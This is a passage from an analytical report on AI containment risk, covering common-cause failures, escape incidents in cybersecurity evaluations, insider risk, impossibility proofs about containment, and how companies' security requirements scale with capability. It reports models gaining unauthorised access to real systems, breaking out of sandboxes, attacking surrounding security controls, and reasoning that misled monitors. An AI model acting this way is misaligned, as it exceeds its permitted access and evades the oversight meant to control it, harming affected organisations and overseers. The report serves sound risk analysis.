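Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flaw in software they share. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause defeats both layers with probability 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. The remaining failures coincide by chance with probability (0.9 × 0.03)² = 0.00073. The total is about 0.37%, four times the figure for independent layers.

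Adding layers doesn't solve the problem. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the total failure probability from 0.37% to about 0.30%, and a hundred more would barely change it, because the shared cause can make every layer fail at once. In the theft example, a failure probability of 0.3% gives a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, three times the limit. No number of these layers will meet the limit unless the developer reduces the shared fraction from a tenth to about a thirtieth.

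*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that always fail together give no more protection than one. The paper therefore recommends that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. For example, pairing a layer that fails 3% of the time with one that fails 10% of the time, for entirely unrelated reasons, gives a combined failure rate of 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.30%. This is lower than the 0.37% found above for two 3% layers with a shared weakness.

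Agents that run on the same model also share a cause of failure. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated agents that handle money. A single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses 99% of the time. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, losses averaged out and the reserve fell to $153 per agent. When all 256 agents were built on one model, it fell only to $782 per agent, because the same attack could affect them all. The dollar figures are illustrative, but the pattern would hold for any fleet with a large enough shared weakness.

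### Configuration mistakes

A configuration mistake can defeat containment, as happened in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models had to break into the computers of a fictional company. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed.

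In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs, all in environments built by the same firm. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed without finding any other incidents as serious.

The rate depends greatly on the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is 1 in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is 1 in 69 million. The earlier example assumed a developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a year and allowed one escape per century. That developer would have 43 escapes a year at the first rate and one every 69 years at the second.

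Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary work. The larger collection includes many transcripts from settings where this mistake could not have happened. The smaller one consists of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told the models to attack something and deliberately left off the safeguards it puts on released models. The seven runs also aren't independent evidence about configuration mistakes, since they involved only one partner and four of them were repeats of the same test. To estimate this part of the floor, a developer would need to know how often people set up an environment wrongly and how long the mistake lasts.

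The incidents give some evidence of how long an intrusion can go unnoticed. The earliest was in January, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July, when it began a review after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A stronger isolation design would have made no difference, because the isolation wasn't in place. Anthropic lists measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke out of an environment that was isolated. That is a control failure, so it belongs in p rather than in the floor.

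A model can decline to misuse an open connection, so its own restraint is a second layer of protection. That layer was weak in these incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If those figures carried over to real situations, restraint would reduce the risk by a factor of 1.25 to 3.3, while even the lowest safety integrity level requires a tenfold reduction. Anthropic is cautious about whether the figures do carry over.

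The same incident is a real example of a shared cause. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident, because the reasoning that led the model to treat its surroundings as simulated also misled the monitors. Other safeguards, including monitors that block actions as they happen, did better. These findings all come from Anthropic, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

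### Insiders, permitted use and unknown hazards

Controls aimed at outsiders cannot remove the risk from employees who need access to the weights. Suppose 20 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of doing so for a thief, whether for money or under threat. That makes 0.0002 thefts a year. If each theft has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, as before, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, or a tenth of the limit. With 200 such employees, this risk alone would equal the limit. The company can reduce it by giving fewer people access or by requiring two people to approve each copy, though the second measure is less effective if both take orders from the same manager.

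A system can also do harm without leaving its permitted environment. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. There was therefore no barrier to the internet that could have failed. Stronger barriers elsewhere would not have prevented these actions, though a narrower permission might have.

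Customers can misuse a model in the same way, with access that the developer sold to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Containment doesn't reduce this risk, so the floor must include it if a single limit covers all harm from the model. In the earlier example with four hazards, customer misuse had its own share of the risk budget, so adding it to the floor for theft would count it twice.

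If a regulator has already set aside a reserve for unknown hazards, the developer shouldn't subtract them again. If nobody has, they belong in the floor, along with the chance that the risk argument itself contains a mistake. In a critique that MIRI published, Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer compare AI companies with the petroleum industry, which separates "known" risks, each with a documented plan or a manager's approval, from "unknown" ones that the organisation had not expected. After an accident or a near miss, investigators try to move risks from the unknown group to the known one. This gradually lowers the floor, but it requires accidents small enough to learn from.

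Collman, Rogero and Brewer also warn that against an opponent who searches for gaps, covering 99% of the possible routes may stop only 1% of attacks. The figures are rhetorical, but the formula does ignore attackers who adapt, because it treats the floor as fixed. Thieves who find the network too hard to enter may start bribing employees. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort responds to better detection by concentrating on irreversible actions that detection can't stop. Stronger controls can raise the floor, so a developer that improves its network security should then re-estimate the insider risk.

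### A small risk every year

A small risk that no control removes adds little over a few decades. If that risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit in the theft example, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.25% over 50 years but 39% over 10,000 years.

If the risk in year 1 is p₁, in year 2 is p₂ and so on, the probability of getting through all the years without a catastrophe is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

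For small risks, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), so this product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the yearly risks. If the sum grows without limit, the probability of survival falls towards zero. It stays above zero only if the yearly risks fall fast enough for their sum to be finite and no single year is certain to bring disaster.

The table compares four cases that all start at 1% in the first year.

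| Yearly risk | Survival for 100 years | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Falls by a tenth each year until it reaches 0.1% | 84% | 34% | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in the floor. It lowers the chance of survival by six percentage points over the first century, but from 90% to 34% over a thousand years. Taking "forever" too literally can mislead, as the second row shows. The risk there falls too slowly for its sum to be finite, so the chance of survival eventually approaches zero, but it would take about 10^30 years to drop to one half.

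In practice, the risk that no control removes is unlikely to stay constant, because people fix old weaknesses and new systems bring new ones. For long-term survival, repairs have to keep outpacing new weaknesses. A developer deciding on next year's security can reasonably ignore this, but anyone who wants AI to remain safe for many centuries can't rely on a fixed annual limit on risk.

Risk accumulates only while the danger continues. A 0.5% risk taken every year adds up to 39% over a century, whereas the same risk taken once remains 0.5%. It can therefore be reasonable to accept a higher risk from a single event than from each year of a permanent activity. A training run creates a continuing risk even though it happens once, because the company has to guard the resulting weights for as long as a stolen copy would be dangerous. A company that trains a new model every year also repeats the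 risk of the training run itself every year.

The survival formula also assumes that only one catastrophe can happen, as with extinction. After recoverable harm, a company can compensate the victims and investigators can find the cause, so the next year may be safer. For such harm, expected loss per year is a better guide than the chance of getting through every year unharmed. Theft of a model's weights falls between these cases. The theft is irreversible because nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy, but much of the damage that thieves do with the model may be recoverable.

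### What the impossibility proofs cover

Some computer scientists argue that perfect containment is impossible in principle, which would seem to mean that the risk can never be zero. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known version of this argument, which concerns a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. It relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

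The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm humans. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist.

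To apply this to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They also define a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed box with no connection to the outside doesn't meet that definition, because it blocks harmless actions too. The proof rules out a gatekeeper that never makes a mistake in either direction, but not one that errs on the side of caution and so gives up some of the system's benefits.

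*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, also objects that the theorem is about a procedure for all programs, while a developer has to judge a particular one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER concedes that the behaviour of a complex system may still be very hard to predict in practice.

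Two other papers differ on how much such design could achieve. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary model, and conclude that safety should come from the architecture, including a guarantee that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this makes it possible to check one fixed system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. If the system can rewrite itself, no general method can determine whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. This is a good reason to repeat a containment assessment after every substantial modification, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often a modification will cause an escape.

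The newest result of this kind shows most clearly why undecidability doesn't give a probability. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every forbidden action by watching the program. But it can't certify every safe program, because a program that has behaved well so far might do something forbidden at the next step. A time limit makes every program checkable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right takes nearly as long as the program would take to reach the limit.

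Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises in 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But every gatekeeper that took a shortcut was wrong about the program written to defeat it, at every time limit he tried. Although the same theorem applies in both cases, the error rate ranges from zero to 100% depending on where the programs come from. An AI agent's code is not random, and it may or may not be hostile, so neither rate applies to it.

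A gatekeeper can still avoid ever approving a forbidden program if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule of this kind on complete sets of small model programs. The rule never approved a forbidden program, but the share of safe programs it approved fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the programs grew from three states to five. So a developer may be able to lower the minimum risk by accepting a less useful system, and the loss of usefulness may grow as systems get more complex.

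None of these theorems gives a number for the floor. They would hold whether the risk from a particular system were one in a trillion or one in two. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which is compatible with any limit above zero. The proofs do count against any promise of zero risk from a fully general system, but few developers need to make that promise to meet their limit.

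### Risk budgets that monitoring cannot meet

Nagaraj and Lee prove a more practical impossibility result, for AI agents that can take irreversible actions, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall. They consider three kinds of control: review, which detects and blocks harmful actions; reversibility, which limits or undoes the damage; and prevention, which makes an action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent permission to take it. They show that if the irreversible harm is large and frequent enough, no amount of spending on review and reversibility will bring the risk within the limit.

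The result rests on four assumptions:

- The total harm is a sum of separate harms, each of which the controls reduce by some proportion.
- Review and reversibility can bring recoverable harm as close to zero as the company likes, with each extra unit removing a fixed proportion of what is left.
- Only prevention affects the irreversible harm, and each irreversible catastrophe costs at least a known amount.
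- The company limits its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, and has to meet this limit under the worst of a fixed list of attack scenarios.

In their example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.594% of sessions under the worst scenario. Out of a million sessions, the worst 1% are 10,000 sessions, and catastrophes can account for about 5,940 of them. Even if every other loss were zero, the average over those 10,000 sessions would be at least

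5,940 × $50,000 ÷ 10,000 = about $29,700.

The company's limit is $2,500, so review and reversibility can't meet it, no matter how much the company spends on them. When Nagaraj and Lee simulated the losses, the lowest achievable average loss was even higher, at about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The cheapest solution that met all their limits prevented 99% of the catastrophic actions.

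This is the floor formula with a floor above the limit, except that it uses losses in the worst sessions instead of average risk. A designer can do the calculation before building anything. If the result exceeds the limit, the company knows that it has to take away a permission instead of hiring more reviewers.

The third assumption is the weak point because it presupposes most of the conclusion. A reviewer who has to approve each payment before it goes out can stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result weakens in proportion to the share of catastrophic actions that review blocks. With their numbers, the simple calculation rules review out unless it blocks at least 92% of those actions, and meeting the limit with the simulated losses requires blocking at least 98%. In a separate simulation where review could block such actions, it still let through about 6.6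 catastrophes per 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year at a million sessions a year, because reviewers miss some actions and can become overloaded. These figures are all illustrative, so they don't show that any real company is in this position.

The result for longer periods has a similar weakness. It assumes that irreversible events occur at a constant rate that monitoring can't influence, so the probability that one eventually happens is the same under every monitoring policy, and only changes to the system's design can reduce it. This assumption is reasonable for an action that takes effect faster than anyone can respond, but much less so for an agent that needs hours to escape, since an operator might notice and shut it down.

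The theorem is more encouraging for containment than it sounds, because keeping an agent away from a payment system or an outside network is a form of prevention. It can remove a route to harm, whereas monitoring can only make harm by that route less likely. But the company loses any useful work the agent would have done with that access, and the barrier has to be in place when the agent runs, which it was not in Anthropic's tests.

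## Raising the requirement as AI systems become more capable

A calculation of required strength applies to one system at one time. The next model may attract more thieves, do more harm once stolen, and be better at escaping its environment, so controls that were strong enough for the old model can be too weak for the new one. A developer therefore needs a rule for how the requirement rises with capability, and needs it early enough to build the stronger controls.

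### How capability enters the formula

In the theft example, the required reduction in risk was

attempts × chance of catastrophe after a theft ÷ limit = 2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,000.

Capability can raise both of the first two inputs. A more capable model is worth more to thieves, so more of them try to steal it, and they can do more with it afterwards. Suppose a later model attracts 20 serious attempts a year and half of all thefts would lead to a catastrophe. If the limit stays the same, the required reduction is

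20 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 100,000.

Both inputs have risen tenfold, so the controls must be a hundred times stronger. They may now fail in at most 1 in 100,000 attempts, down from 1 in 1,000. This is the strictest end of SIL 4, the highest level for industrial safety equipment.

Once the chance of catastrophe reaches 50%, it can at most double, but the severity can keep rising. If the limit is on expected deaths, a tenfold rise in deaths per catastrophe makes the requirement another ten times stricter. If the limit applies only to catastrophes above a certain size, the requirement changes only if more incidents exceed that size.

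Greater capability can also weaken the controls, especially those that confine agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra, the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser, broke out of the browser's sandbox (a sealed-off area for running untrusted code) and ran commands on the computer. Developers also use sandboxes to confine agents. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1 in 1,000 attempts by today's model and 1 in 100 attempts by its successor. If the requirement has tightened from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the sandbox is now 1,000 times too weak. The higher inherent risk accounts for a factor of 100 and the weaker sandbox for a factor of 10.

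More capable agents don't necessarily try to break containment more often. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable model, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to Astra's better alignment training. The tests ran without the usual safeguards and don't measure how often the models would attempt such attacks in ordinary work, but they show that a developer can't infer the number of attempts from a capability score.

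If each effect grows as a power of capability, the exponents add. For example, if doubling capability doubles the number of attempts, the chance of harm after a failure, and the rate at which existing controls fail, the shortfall grows eightfold with each doubling. The requirement rises faster than capability whenever the exponents sum to more than one.

Any rule for raising the requirement as capability grows depends on how capability is measured, and no measure has a natural unit. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark isn't 1.5 times as capable as one that scores 60%. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, so a requirement tied to that score would not rise for Astra's successors, however much more capable they were. It is safer to tie the requirement to estimates of attempts to break containment and the harm that could result, and to use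 benchmark scores only as evidence for those estimates.

### Continuous and stepped requirements

Under the formula, any rise in inherent risk requires an equal rise in containment strength. But a company can't move its servers to a slightly safer building every month, and nobody can measure capability well enough to tell that a new model needs 7% more protection. Companies therefore raise the requirement in steps, each time a model reaches a new capability threshold.

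If the requirement rises in steps, controls can be too weak for models just below the next threshold. Suppose the thresholds are set at the capability levels where a model needs a 100-fold, a 1,000-fold and a 10,000-fold reduction in risk. The table compares controls just strong enough for the least capable model on each step with controls strong enough for the most capable one.

| Reduction the model needs | Risk if controls suit the bottom of the step | Risk if controls suit the top of the step |
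|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 × limit | 0.1 × limit |
| 300 | 3 × limit | 0.3 × limit |
| 990 | 9.9 × limit | 0.99 × limit |
| 1,000 | 1 × limit | 0.1 × limit |

Whoever writes the schedule should choose each step's controls for the most capable model that the step allows. If the controls suit only the least capable model in the step, a developer can follow the rules exactly and still run almost ten times the tolerable risk. Choosing controls for the most capable model keeps the risk within the limit, though it over-protects less capable models by up to a factor of ten.

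Smaller steps reduce both problems. If the requirement has to rise 10,000-fold in total, two steps leave a gap of up to 100-fold, four leave a gap of up to 10-fold and eight leave a gap of up to about 3-fold. But each step needs its own threshold, test and set of controls, and current tests could hardly distinguish eight levels.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers severe risks from the company's most advanced models, shows the gap in practice. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower thresholds called "tracked capability levels". One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers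 models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out that they would undermine human control. These thresholds add a stage below the critical levels, but Google recommends no particular security level for either.

### Safety margins

Developers assess capability only from time to time, and they can underestimate it. If inherent risk doubled every four months, for example, it would rise 2.8-fold between assessments six months apart, or 1.7-fold between assessments three months apart. Controls that only just met the requirement at one assessment would soon be too weak. Developers can cover this growth with a safety margin, either by using stronger controls or by setting a threshold that triggers them earlier.

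Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up, but it doesn't publish how far below the critical level they are set.

A precise safety margin is of little use if nobody can measure whether it still holds. Anthropic's early policy set a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't support confident predictions of that kind. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they may have underestimated its capabilities, though Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

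OpenAI gained a safety margin without needing a forecast by acting as soon as it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Acting early gave OpenAI 25 days, which is enough time to change network settings but not to rebuild a data centre.

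### Lead time

Some controls take years to build, so the developer has to design them for a model that doesn't exist yet. If inherent risk doubles every D months and the controls take L months to build, the requirement will have risen by a factor of

2^(L ÷ D)

by the time they are ready. With the hypothetical doubling time of four months and controls that take three years, there are nine doublings and the requirement rises 512-fold.

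| Time to build | Risk doubles every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 23-fold | 8-fold |

In the theft example, a developer that began building containment today for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would need 1 in 512,000 by the time it finished, which is well beyond SIL 4. If it kept the original design, the risk of theft would be about 1 in 20 a year instead of 1 in 10,000.

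These doubling times aren't measurements, and growth this fast couldn't continue in the same way for long. The chance of catastrophe after a theft can rise at most 20-fold, from 5% to 100%, so a 512-fold increase in risk would also require thieves to make about 51 serious attempts a year instead of two. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, so a developer unsure whether risk doubles every four months or every eight doesn't know whether to plan for a 512-fold or a 23-fold rise.

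Even in the slowest case in the table, a warning that a model is close to a threshold comes far too late to start a three-year project. The developer has to start on slow measures, such as buildings and hardware, when the model still needs only a small fraction of the protection they will provide, but can leave faster ones, such as monitoring and network rules, until later.

Google's framework doesn't fully allow for this. Google would apply its highest level of security to models that can automate AI research, and it expects that level to include stronger data-centre security. But it may wait to choose specific measures until a model reaches the threshold, because it can't always foresee which ones will be suitable. Although this is a good reason to wait before choosing a monitoring system, it is a poor reason to delay work on a building.

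### What the companies' schedules require

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, has four capability thresholds. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Two of the industry-wide recommendations would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to withstand standard operations by leading state hackers. One is for models that help skilled teams make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The other is for models that greatly accelerate research in fields such as AI, energy or weapons. Anthropic's working test for that acceleration is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

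Anthropic's policy includes SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone, so the policy is not a promise of SL4. For the new weapons, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3. For research automation, it plans ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, and AI that searches those records for threats.

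Anthropic has since revised the policy three times, reaching version 3.3 on 26 May, but its log lists no change to the recommended security levels. Version 3.1 clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

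Google ties its thresholds more directly to RAND's scale. It recommends "security level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with additions against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. The levels refer to RAND's goals, not its detailed lists of measures. Google can accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

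The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High capability level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary posted when that version came out, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

OpenAI had to specify stricter safeguards in a hurry in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and its model Astra appeared to be reaching the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the strictest security now applies to work with Astra and to all other cyber-related work. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one component isn't enough to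 reach the internet, like the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI's written framework is catching up more slowly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify this was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by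 stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

The table compares the three schedules. "SL" refers to RAND's scale, and the OpenAI column combines its framework with its measures since August.

| Capability | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | SL2 plus additions | Security controls at High; no SL |
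| Help with new weapons deadlier than COVID-19 | ASL-3 or better; about SL4 recommended for the industry | No separate threshold | Safeguards during development at Critical; no SL |
| Severe cyberattacks | No separate threshold | SL2 plus additions | Strictest isolation and monitoring at Critical; no SL |
| Large acceleration of AI research | Security research projects; about SL4 recommended for the industry | SL3 | Security controls at High; no SL |
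| Full automation of AI research | Same as the row above | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Safeguards during development at Critical; no SL |

For a large acceleration of AI research, Anthropic recommends about SL4 and Google recommends SL3. Google recommends the lower level because it expects the acceleration to come from a whole system of models and working methods, which would make stolen weights alone less useful. That may be right, but neither company gives a risk estimate that would show which level is enough.

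Google and Anthropic use RAND's levels mainly to describe protection against thieves, whereas OpenAI's new measures mostly confine agents. Google notes that its security levels also help stop a model from stealing its own weights, but concedes that RAND didn't design the scale for this. None of the three companies states a maximum acceptable probability of theft or escape.

### From lists of controls to arguments

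Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Version 3.0 keeps the term for protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic instead recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that certain people, or the AI itself, won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future capabilities, because it can't yet predict in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which measures will make it safe.

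A safety argument can account for changes in the threat. Anthropic would base security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. If a major state joined such a regime, developers would no longer have to treat it as a threat, and the required strength would fall with the expected number of attempts. A fixed list would still require the same controls. A good argument also has to address the risk itself, while a company can satisfy every item on a list and still be unsafe.

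The requirement can no longer be checked in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge which arguments are adequate, probably through national regulation. Until that happens, companies write their arguments under commercial pressure and also decide whether those arguments are strong enough.

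A company can also weaken a list, but outsiders can see the change. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only those working for a state, and anyone could compare the two. Outsiders would have no such change to find if a company merely became more easily persuaded by its own arguments.

Arguments also do little to solve the problem of lead time, because an engineer who is told to "make a strong argument in three years" still doesn't know what to build now. It would work better to use a fixed list for slow measures, such as secure buildings and hardware, and arguments for measures that a company can change in weeks. Both should be based on the same maximum failure probability, so that a company can't lower the standard by switching from one to the other.

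### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues found weaknesses beyond risk tolerance, where all twelve companies scored below 25%. The median score across all 65 criteria, which they took from Campos and colleagues' framework, was 18%. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved scientific problems.

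Scores varied more on the criteria for containment thresholds, which measured how clearly a company states, in words and in measurable terms, the level of security it needs at each level of capability.

| Company | Containment thresholds in words |
|---|---|
| G42 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Meta | 75% |
| Most others | Below 50% |
| OpenAI | 10% |

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest for stating, for example, that even a state-sponsored malicious group should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. OpenAI scored lowest because it didn't state how much containment would be enough. Only two companies scored above zero on measurable thresholds. Google DeepMind got 50% for using RAND's security levels and matching them to capabilities, which is generous if a measurable threshold should include a failure probability.

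Stelling and colleagues also looked for evidence that each pair of thresholds keeps risk below the company's tolerance. No company scored above 50%, and half scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as more skilled attackers. A company that raises its requirement only when its own model improves would miss a rise in the number of attempts.

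The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A company can therefore score well while breaking its promises, and one with excellent security does badly if its document is short. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework and disclosed this in the study. This is a reason to read the framework's wording as well as its score, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

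Several of the documents have changed since the study, so the 18% median describes an earlier set. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and criticised it for defining no containment threshold for the level after ASL-3. Version 3.0 mentions SL4 for very capable models, but only as an industry recommendation, so it only partly answers the criticism. Google DeepMind had declined to set conditions for accepting risks from misaligned models. Version 3.1 of its framework sets some, though they rely on Google's judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI has tightened its practice since August, but the study scored only frameworks, so those measures would count only once they were part of a framework.

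### Europe's code and proposals in Washington

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses a stepped schedule that each company writes for itself. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must define measurable risk tiers, normally based on capability, for each systemic risk it identifies. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached. The company must also include a safety margin for later gains in capability, errors in its assessments, and controls that might fail or be bypassed. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

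Each signatory to the Code names the kinds of attacker its security should withstand, including outsiders and insiders, based on its models' current and expected capabilities. Including expected capabilities gives regulators a basis for asking how far in advance a company will have its protection in place. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, which makes sense because stealing the exempt model would add little risk. The Code doesn't set a common risk limit or security level, so two companies can comply with very different amounts of protection.

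A US Senate proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would replace these separate schedules with a single one. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

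The scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A shared scale would let outsiders compare companies and would stop a developer from choosing its own thresholds. But the agencies would have to revise the AI levels far more often, because a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools, while a sample of a known virus is about as dangerous next year as it is today. They would also need to choose safeguards strong enough for the most dangerous systems within each level. Otherwise, systems just below the next level would have too little protection, as they do under the companies' schedules.

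Legislation also takes time to come into force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills on frontier AI that were before the US Congress in December and judges the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the hypothetical doubling time of four months, inherent risk would rise 23-fold in that period.

The same bill would address the problem of lead time differently, by letting the government's AI standards centre require companies to state, and keep to, limits on how fast capabilities grow. In the formula for lead time, this lengthens D instead of shortening L. If controls take three years to build and a developer can plan for a tenfold increase in the requirement, inherent risk can double at most once every 11 months or so. A regulator could use this calculation to set a limit on capability growth,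 but it would need an estimate of how capability and risk are related.

### How steeply the requirement should rise

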